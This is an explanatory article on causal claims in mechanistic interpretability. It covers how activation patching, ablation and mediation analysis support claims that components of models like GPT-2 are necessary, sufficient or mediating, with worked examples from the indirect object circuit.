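# Necessity, sufficiency and mediation in claims about the components of neural networks

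## What the three claims say about a network

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The work is largely experimental. A researcher switches off one part of the network, or overwrites its output with a value from a different input, and measures how the behaviour changes. Researchers draw three kinds of causal claim from such experiments: that a part is necessary for a behaviour, that it is sufficient for the behaviour, or that it mediates the behaviour. All three words also have looser everyday meanings, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from shifting between meanings. A part can be necessary or sufficient without being both, and neither finding shows the route by which the part affects the behaviour.

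Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that suits intervention. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from the stream at one position to the stream at another. A head's query and key vectors determine which tokens it draws on, or "attends to", and its value vectors determine what it carries over. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. A final matrix turns the stream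 into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a token with a higher logit is a more probable continuation.

Because heads and layers all add to the same sum, a researcher can change one contribution without changing the others, until later layers take the altered sum as input and compute something different. Here, a component is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head or an MLP layer. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A representation is a vector of activations, or a direction or subspace in the space of such vectors, that researchers take to stand for some piece of information.

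### The indirect object task

The most common example in this literature comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject and his name occurs twice, so a simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

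They traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Job on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by another route, using what the Previous Token Heads wrote |
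| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the last position, where it turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the right answer's score |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Copy the name to the output when the Name Movers are out of action |

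### Taking a contribution away and putting it back

The oldest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Setting the output to zero can cause problems because later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used the average activation instead. Every ordinary prompt for the task repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would preserve the information that some name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names in the same grammatical template, which keeps the grammar and removes the repetition.

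Activation patching takes its replacement from another run of the same network. It needs a pair of inputs: a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, built the corrupted prompt by changing the second occurrence of the subject's name. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer flips to "John". They then ran the model three times:

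1. on the clean prompt, storing the activations;
2. on the corrupted prompt, recording the output;
3. on the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation overwritten by its stored clean value.

Everything downstream of the overwritten component computes as usual from what it now receives. This is denoising: clean activations go into a corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour returns. Zhang and Nanda scored it as the share of the lost logit difference that comes back,

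$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 when the patch achieves nothing and 1 when it restores the clean result. Noising goes the other way. The researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and looks for the loss of the behaviour.

Patching the S-Inhibition Heads has a strong effect in both directions. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads' clean values in the corrupted run, the score was 1.04, a full recovery. Wang and colleagues had done the reverse with the same kind of name swap, overwriting the heads' outputs in the clean run, and the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The logit for "John" was now higher than the logit for "Mary" by nearly as much as it had been lower before, although the prompt had not changed.

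### Necessity and sufficiency, with their conditions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noising tests whether activations are necessary to *maintain* a behaviour, while denoising tests whether they are sufficient to *restore* it. A component is necessary for a behaviour if replacing its normal activation with a stated value substantially lowers the metric on a stated set of inputs. It is sufficient if supplying its clean activation restores the metric on runs that otherwise lack the behaviour, with the rest of the network in a stated condition. Either claim is incomplete unless it specifies the behaviour, the metric, the inputs and the replacement value, because changing any of these can change the answer.

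The choice of inputs can determine which heads an experiment finds. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three Name Mover Heads when they swapped the second name and used logit difference as the metric. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. In their explanation, changing the second name traces which name is the indirect object or where it stands, while replacing the names in the first clause traces where the model processes the names themselves.

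A poor metric can also hide a component. When Zhang and Nanda used the probability of the right answer as their metric, they missed one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads. The corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could hardly lower it further. Logit difference has no such floor, and they found both heads with it. Even the claim that GPT-2 small can do this task depends on the scoring. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The gap probably arises because a model can rank Mary above John and still rank a third word first, though the two sets of prompts may also differ.

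*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that replacing a component's value with a constant, such as zero or an average, picks up any component that matters in any way. Suppose the task is to choose between "is" and "are" after a noun. Ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may hurt performance on sentences about dogs, but the neuron has no general role in grammatical agreement. A replacement from a matched prompt (singular noun against plural) isolates components that respond to grammatical number, but misses everything else the task requires. The same component can therefore have a large ablation effect and a negligible noising effect.

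Recent overviews often give definitions that are stronger than their tests can support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and then offers denoising as the test. But in a denoising run, the other heads and all the MLP layers are also active. They process a corrupted prompt that shares nearly everything with the clean one, including the grammar and the cue that a name should come next. The test therefore supports a much weaker claim, that the component is sufficient when the rest of the network is active and processing such a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses more defensible wording, necessity "on a distribution" and sufficiency "in a context". *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise treats a reported effect as an average over a particular population of intervention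 tests, so a different population may give a different effect.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Heimersheim and Nanda show the independence of the two claims with a toy circuit. Components A and B feed into C, and of the three only C connects to the output. Write 1 for a clean activation and 0 for a corrupted one. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), the possibilities are these:

| A | B | How the state arises | Behaviour |
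|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clean run | Present |
| 0 | 1 | Noising A, or denoising B | Absent |
| 1 | 0 | Noising B, or denoising A | Absent |
| 0 | 0 | Corrupted run | Absent |

If either input is enough (an OR gate), the middle rows change:

| A | B | How the state arises | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clean run | Present |
| 0 | 1 | Noising A, or denoising B | Present |
| 1 | 0 | Noising B, or denoising A | Present |
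| 0 | 0 | Corrupted run | Absent |

Noising A and denoising B put this small network in the same state, but noising is compared with the clean run and denoising with the corrupted run. Under AND, noising A destroys the behaviour and denoising A restores nothing, so A is necessary but insufficient. Under OR, noising A does no damage and denoising A restores everything, so A is sufficient but unnecessary. A component can also fail both tests and still contribute to the behaviour. For example, if the behaviour appears when A and B are both clean, or when two other components D and E are, then noising or denoising A alone has no effect.

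Wang and colleagues found something close to the OR pattern in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the Backup Name Mover Heads made up most of the loss. A researcher who ran only that test would conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter, yet in the intact model they have the largest positive direct effect on the answer of any heads.

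Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates in GPT-2 small by searching for important connections on this task, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did, meaning that its contribution adds to the others. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two; for OR connections, removing one did little; for ADDER connections, the second removal added a lot. The labels were somewhat likely to pass this check, since they already came from interventions on the same connections, and the sorting goes wrong if one search keeps many more connections than the other. It is more informative that AND gates mostly joined heads with different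 jobs and OR gates joined heads with the same job, which fits the Name Movers and their backups. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, so the two truth tables are best read as limiting cases, with most real components necessary or sufficient to a degree.

### Two meanings of "mediates"

Mueller and colleagues use "mediator" for any component that stands between input and output and carries part of the input's effect. They measure this by setting the component to the value it takes on another input and recording the change in the output, called the indirect effect. In this sense the S-Inhibition Heads mediate the effect of the repeated name on the answer, and the drop from 3.55 to −3.16 is good evidence for it. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the word in much the same sense for an image classifier, counting components as causal mediators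 if they pass a sufficiency test and a necessity test. In the necessity test, zeroing the eight filters most associated with the correct class lowered accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, while zeroing random filters lowered it by 3.6 points. This shows that the chosen filters matter but leaves open what happens between them and the output.

Wang and colleagues use the same verb for a relation between two components, calling a head's effect indirect when its influence is "mediated by another head". Their account of the task depends on the claim that the S-Inhibition Heads affect the answer *through* the Name Mover Heads. Noising the S-Inhibition Heads as a whole could not establish this, so the researchers used path patching to change only what those heads send to the Name Movers' queries. The logit difference dropped, and the Name Movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

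Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that such an experiment has to tell apart. Component A may affect the output through B, or A may affect the output directly while B also reads from A and boosts or dampens the result. Patching whole components looks the same in both cases, but path patching distinguishes them. The same ambiguity arises when B is a representation, such as a direction in the residual stream, instead of a head. A head and a direction can each carry the input's effect to the output even though the head's effect doesn't pass through the direction.

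Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a sentence such as "this head mediates the behaviour" is a causal claim, and that whoever makes it should state the exact quantity and the class of interventions behind it. Anyone claiming mediation should at least name both ends of the path and what lies between them.

### What a circuit claim adds

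A circuit is a set of components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues evaluate a circuit by ablating everything outside it and running what remains. The claim is that the set as a whole performs the behaviour about as well as the full network and leaves out nothing the network uses. Stricter versions add that the set contains nothing unused. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest such set.

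A single component can be sufficient to restore an answer without being the whole circuit. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the effects of the earlier parts. The neuron is therefore sufficient to restore the answer, but it is only a cross-section of the circuit, and someone who used only denoising would miss the head.

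Noising has the opposite weakness, because it misses redundant parts. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists two assumptions that researchers who use activation patching commonly leave unstated: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, and that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. The Backup Name Mover Heads violate the second assumption in the field's best-known example. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the usual evidence for a circuit as an effect of one chosen ablation on the prompts tested, which does not yet show that the circuit is the only possible location of the behaviour.

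## Direct effects, indirect effects and interaction

Claims of mediation usually rest on quantities from epidemiology and statistics, where researchers want to know how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable and how much does not. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the notions of a direct effect now in use all go back to early papers by Robins, an epidemiologist and statistician. Under each notion, a treatment has a direct effect if the outcome would have differed had the treatment differed while the intermediate variable "remained unchanged", but the notions define "unchanged" in different ways.

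Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches to explain the disagreement. Patients with a headache take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is the difference in recovery between giving it and withholding it when patients are free to take aspirin. The controlled direct effect is that difference when everyone takes a fixed dose of aspirin in both conditions. The natural direct effect is the difference when each patient takes, in both conditions, the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

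The two direct effects can differ even for one person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect at a non-zero dose of aspirin is positive.

Indirect effects were harder to define. A researcher can block the aspirin route by holding aspirin constant, but there is no variable to hold constant that would block only the drug's direct action. Pearl solved this by withholding the drug and giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. Any resulting change in recovery is due to the aspirin and is called the natural indirect effect. Robins and Sander Greenland had defined the same quantity in 1992 and called it the pure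 indirect effect.

### Four runs of one network

In a patching experiment, the clean and corrupted inputs take the place of drug and no drug, and the component's activation takes the place of aspirin. Write $a$ for the clean input and $a'$ for the corrupted one, and $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ for the component's activation on each. Then $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the clean input when the component has its corrupted activation, and $Y(a)$ is the output of the ordinary clean run. Two inputs and two activations make four possible runs. Suppose they give these outputs:

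| | Component corrupted | Component clean |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network corrupted | 0 | 3 |
| Rest of the network clean | 4 | 5 |

The total effect is 5. Denoising the component raises the output from 0 to 3, which is the pure indirect effect. Changing everything except the component raises it from 0 to 4, which is the pure direct effect. These add up to 7, two more than the total. The missing term is the interaction,

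$$INT = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = 5 - 3 - 4 + 0 = -2,$$

and with it the sum comes out right: $5 = 3 + 4 - 2$. Noising the component lowers the output from 5 to 4, an effect of 1. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that what researchers often take for the indirect effect is really a pure indirect effect plus a mediated interaction. Here that is $1 = 3 - 2$.

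Pearl and VanderWeele use the same words for different comparisons:

| Comparison | Value | VanderWeele's name | Pearl's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(a) - Y(a')$ | 5 | Total effect | Total effect |
| $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$ | 3 | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect |
| $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$ | 4 | Pure direct effect | Natural direct effect |
| $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$ | 1 | Natural (or total) indirect effect | Natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with its sign flipped |
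| All four runs, as above | −2 | Mediated interaction | None |

So "natural indirect effect" refers to 3 in one paper and 1 in another, for the same component and the same data. Calling the 3 the "pure indirect effect" and the 1 the "noising effect" avoids this ambiguity. Pearl's definitions also cover the noising effect, since he proved that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change is from clean to corrupted, so its indirect effect is $4 - 5 = -1$ and the total effect is $4 - (-1) = 5$.

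The "pure" effect of 3 is only what the component contributes when everything around it is corrupted. The word "pure" can mislead by suggesting that 3 is the component's own contribution and that the −2 contaminates it. A researcher who took the clean run as the baseline would instead call the change from 5 to 4 pure. The interaction is −2 with either baseline. Both indirect effects also include whatever later components do in response to the patch. Finding out which later components carry the effect requires freezing or replay, which set those components to chosen values.

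The logic gates of Heimersheim and Nanda are extreme cases of the same arithmetic. Let the component be one input to the gate and the rest of the network the other. An AND gate outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, so both pure effects are 0, the interaction is 1 and the noising effect is 1. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical version of the AND gate, taken from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates a protein, and the two then act on the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the treatment works. An OR gate outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, so both pure effects are 1, the interaction is −1 and the noising effect is 0.

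The controlled direct effect fixes the component at some value $m$ and changes the rest of the network:

$$CDE(m) = Y(a, m) - Y(a', m).$$

In the example, the direct effect is 4 with the component at its corrupted activation and 2 with it at its clean activation. Zeroing the component sets $m$ to a third value, which requires two more runs and may give a third result. VanderWeele later split the total effect into four parts to account for this dependence on $m$, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out the formulas. The extra part, called the reference interaction, is zero when $m$ is the component's corrupted activation, so three parts are enough for activation patching but not, in general, for ablation with zeros or averages.

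### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Most reported effects are averages over many prompts, and an average can hide effects in opposite directions. In *Causality* (2000), Pearl defined two measures that count individual cases instead. The probability of necessity is the share of cases, among those where both the cause and the outcome occurred, in which the outcome would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the share of cases, among those where neither occurred, in which the cause would have produced the outcome.

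For a component, let $X$ be 1 if its activation is clean and 0 if it is corrupted. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model gives the right answer to the clean prompt and 0 otherwise. $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ are the results when a researcher sets the component to one state or the other and leaves the rest of the run alone. Then

$$PN = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1), \qquad PS = P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0).$$

Noising the component in clean runs gives the first probability, and denoising it in corrupted runs gives the second. Here is an invented result for ten prompts:

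| Prompts | Clean run | Component noised | Corrupted run | Component denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5–6 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 7–8 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9–10 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

On average, noising lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% and denoising raises it from 0% to 20%. Both effects are 20 percentage points, so the average interaction is zero. The component appears to add the same modest amount in any setting.

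The results for individual prompts differ from the averages. Eight clean runs have the right answer and noising makes four of them wrong, so the probability of necessity is 0.5. Noising also corrects two wrong answers, so the number of correct answers falls by only two. All ten corrupted runs have the wrong answer and denoising corrects two, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.2. The component is necessary on prompts 1–4 and sufficient on prompts 5–6, but it is never both on the same prompt. Eight of the ten prompts have an interaction of 1 or −1, and these sum to zero.

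A clinical trial could not show this, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug. Given only the two averages for the clean input, 80% and 60%, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0.25 to 0.5. A network can process the same prompt under both conditions, so a researcher can count the cases directly.

### What exact reruns solve

The natural effects face the same problem in studies of people. To measure a natural direct effect, a researcher has to give a patient the drug together with the dose of aspirin that the patient would have taken without the drug. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, notes that this requires testing the same group twice, and that randomising two groups is no substitute. Researchers usually assume instead that, within groups of similar patients, the dose of aspirin a patient would take without the drug is statistically independent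 of how that patient would fare with the drug at any given dose of aspirin. No experiment can check this assumption directly, because it concerns one patient under two incompatible conditions.

The problem does not arise in a network, because noising a component produces exactly this combination. Confounding does not arise either, since the researcher chooses the input and no hidden factor affects both the component and the output.

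Rerunning a network also overcomes an obstacle to measuring the effect along a single path. In Pearl's example, a treatment X affects Z, Z affects both W and the outcome Y, and W also affects Y. To isolate the route X → Z → W → Y, W must receive the value Z has with treatment, while Y must directly receive the value Z has without it. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl studied such variables, called recanting witnesses, in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005). A patient has only one value of Z at a time, so ordinary experiments cannot recover the effect along this path. Path patching can, because it sends different values of the same activation to different parts of the network.

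Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that every component of a transformer is in this position. The residual stream entering a layer feeds each attention head and also runs past it to later layers. A head's bypass consists of this stream and the outputs of the other heads in its layer. An MLP layer's bypass is the stream that enters it. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of a component's output and its bypass, so the effect of changing one generally depends on the value of the other.

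Even with exact reruns, the component's effect still depends on the state of the bypass. A researcher can measure the effect precisely with a corrupted bypass and again with a clean one, and get 3 and 1. In patient studies the recanting witness makes the effect hard to measure, while in a network the difficulty is how to define the effect, since it has no single value.

### The first use in language models

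Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to language models in what they called a first attempt. To study gender bias, they used an edit to the text as the treatment and neurons or attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect for this prompt was $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6.

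For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as possible continuations. The edit changed "she" to "he". They measured a head's indirect effect by keeping the original sentence but giving the head the attention weights it had on the edited one. What they call the natural indirect effect, following Pearl, is the pure indirect effect. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them together.

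Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of the top heads added up to roughly the total, which they called surprising in such a nonlinear model. They showed that the sum is exact if

$$Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

for every sentence, with $a$ as the edited text and $a'$ as the original. The left side is the noising effect and the right side is the pure indirect effect, so this is the assumption that the interaction is zero. To check it, they plotted one side against the other for every head and sentence. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.78. The slope shows that the two effects are about equal on average. The $R^2$ means that the line leaves 22% of the variation unexplained, so many individual cases did not satisfy the condition exactly.

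The effects of separate heads also added up well. Their sum differed by 0.7% to 11.3% from the effect of changing all the heads at once, depending on the model and dataset. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to only 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another. Their scale may explain part of the gap, because it measures proportional changes in a ratio. If two independent changes each multiply the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9 alone, but together they multiply it by 100 and have an effect of 99. In logits the same two changes would add, so an interaction depends on the metric as well as on the network.

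### Why noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that denoising a single component measures its pure indirect effect, while noising measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The proof also covers components that fit neither the AND nor the OR pattern. It implies that a study that used only denoising would not have included the interaction, so their claim that the interaction has been present in every activation patching study is too strong.

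They then worked out what determines the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean inputs, and $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass. Let $\Psi$ be the function that later layers compute from the residual stream to produce the metric. The four runs are the corners of a parallelogram $P$ in the space of possible stream values, with $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ as its sides. Then

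$$INT = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |INT| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert \, \lVert\delta_B\rVert \, \max_{z \in P} \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi(z) \rVert.$$

The matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla^2 \Psi$, describes the curvature of $\Psi$, and $\bar{H}$ is the average of that matrix over the parallelogram.

For example, suppose the output is the square of the stream, the component adds 1 to the stream when clean, the bypass adds 2, and both add 0 when corrupted. The four outputs are 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the interaction is $9 - 1 - 4 + 0 = 4$. The formula gives the same answer, because the second derivative of a square is 2 and $1 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$. If the output were a straight-line function of the stream, the second derivative and the interaction would both be zero, however far apart the inputs were. A function that flattens out as the stream grows gives a negative interaction, as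 in the example with outputs 0, 3, 4 and 5.

The bound implies that small changes in the component and its bypass produce a small interaction unless the curvature is very high, but it does not guarantee that large changes produce a large one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the effect of distance on six heads in GPT-2 small by gradually moving each head's activation from its clean to its corrupted value. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

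Tests on artificial models can miss interaction altogether. Tracr compiles a written program into a transformer, so researchers can test their methods on a network they already understand. Among 129 such models in a public benchmark, 99 had essentially no interaction for any component or input pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and most operations use only one variable that the corrupted input changes. Good results on these models are therefore little evidence that a patching method can handle interaction.

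### How far the rankings differ

Researchers often rank components by their patching scores and keep the highest-scoring ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its average pure indirect effect and again by its average noising effect, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
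|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. The agreement task changes one word from singular to plural, and the two rankings are almost identical. For the indirect object task, the correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509 when three unrelated names replace the original ones. However, the number of changed words predicts the correlation poorly. In Greater-Than prompts, the model has to complete a range of years, as in "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The corrupted version changes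 only the last two digits of the first year to 01, yet the correlation is still about 0.5. The bound uses distances between activations, and a small edit to the text can change the activations substantially.

A low rank correlation can also overstate how much the rankings disagree in practice, because it weights every head equally and most heads have effects so close to zero that tiny differences can reorder them. Disagreement about the heads with large effects is more serious.

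They do on the indirect object task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as its clean partner, but with three unrelated names. They did not use the averaged activations of Wang and colleagues, because the four-run formula does not apply to an average that no single input produces. The table shows effects, in units of logit difference, for some of the heads in the published circuit. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

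| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by pure indirect effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
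| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 has the largest pure indirect effect of any head. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run moves the logit difference by 2.575 towards the right name. Noising it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels nearly nine-tenths of the effect. L9H6 has the second-largest pure indirect effect, but noising it slightly improves the model's performance, so ranking heads by noising puts it near the bottom, among the heads that harm performance.

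Noising therefore undervalues heads whose contribution shrinks when the rest of the network is working normally. These include L9H9, L9H6 and the four backup heads that Wang and colleagues found to behave most like Name Movers. These backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. The published circuit contains nine of them, classed as Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit, while the pure indirect effect ranks only L5H5 that high. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt repeats no name, so these heads have no repetition to detect. L8H6, an S-Inhibition Head, ranks first by noising but 133rd of 144 by the pure indirect effect, probably because steering the Name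 Movers away from "John" cannot help them copy "Mary" when neither name is in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda's corrupted prompt still contained "Mary", which fits the full recovery they got from the S-Inhibition Heads.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Choosing very similar clean and corrupted prompts reduces the interaction because the experiment then no longer tests some of the heads the task depends on. When the names are swapped, the two rankings nearly agree, but the noising ranking leaves all four Induction Heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which comes second when the names are unrelated.

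Ranking by the pure indirect effect alone removes the interaction from the score but misses the same kind of head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring and reporting the interaction. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that the interaction, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can provide useful clinical information. A large interaction indicates that a head's score depends on the state of the rest of the network, and therefore on the choice of prompts, and that picking the top heads one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. The extra work is modest, since each component needs two patched runs per prompt pair instead of one.

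The signs of the pure indirect effect and the interaction also help distinguish types of heads in GPT-2 small. The Name Movers and most of the backups that resemble them have a large pure indirect effect and a negative interaction. The heads that detect the repeated name have a pure indirect effect near zero and a positive interaction, as do most of the S-Inhibition Heads. The two Negative Name Movers have a negative pure indirect effect and a positive interaction.

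This evidence comes from one circuit in a small model, and Wang and colleagues had already grouped the circuit's heads by other methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may not appear where a function is spread across many components, because each interaction would then mix several relationships. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the pure indirect effect varies between prompts by more than the size of its mean, so the sign or rank of a head's average effect may not hold for a particular prompt.

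A head's interaction score also does not identify the other components responsible for the interaction. The score combines the whole bypass, which is everything that reaches later layers by another route. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interactions, although one supports the right answer and the other works against it. Finding which heads either of them depends on requires experiments that change two components together.

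## Removal experiments and necessity

A researcher who ablates a component has to choose a value to replace its output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the new value can lower performance in two ways. It can delete information about the input that the network was using. It can also cause what they call spoofing, where later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or combine signals that never occurred together in training. The measured drop in performance includes both effects, but only deletion bears on whether the component is necessary for the behaviour.

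### Four replacement values

The four common methods measure different things, and their results can differ widely, as two invented networks show. In network A, a component outputs 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the rest. The later layers subtract 10, so the final output is −1 or 1. In network B, the component outputs −1 or 1 equally often and the later layers square it, so the final output is always 1. The last two columns give the average squared difference between the outputs of the ablated and intact networks.

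| Ablation | Replacement value | Question | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? | 101 | 1 |
| Mean | Its average output | What happens if its output stops varying with the input? | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | Its output on another input, chosen at random | What happens if it carries information about the wrong input? | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the network do with a fixed value here? | 1 | 0 |

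In network A the final output depends entirely on the component, and every method detects this. Zero ablation exaggerates the effect about a hundredfold, because 0 is far outside the component's range and pushes the final output to −10. In network B the component's output varies, but this doesn't affect the final output. Zero and mean ablation still produce an error, because both insert 0, a value the component never outputs.

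The replacement can also hide an effect. If a component adds the same vector to the residual stream on every input, then mean, resample and optimal ablation all leave the network unchanged, even if later layers depend heavily on that vector. Only zero ablation would detect the effect. Missing it is a problem for a researcher who wants to delete the component from the network, but not for one who wants to know which components distinguish Mary from John.

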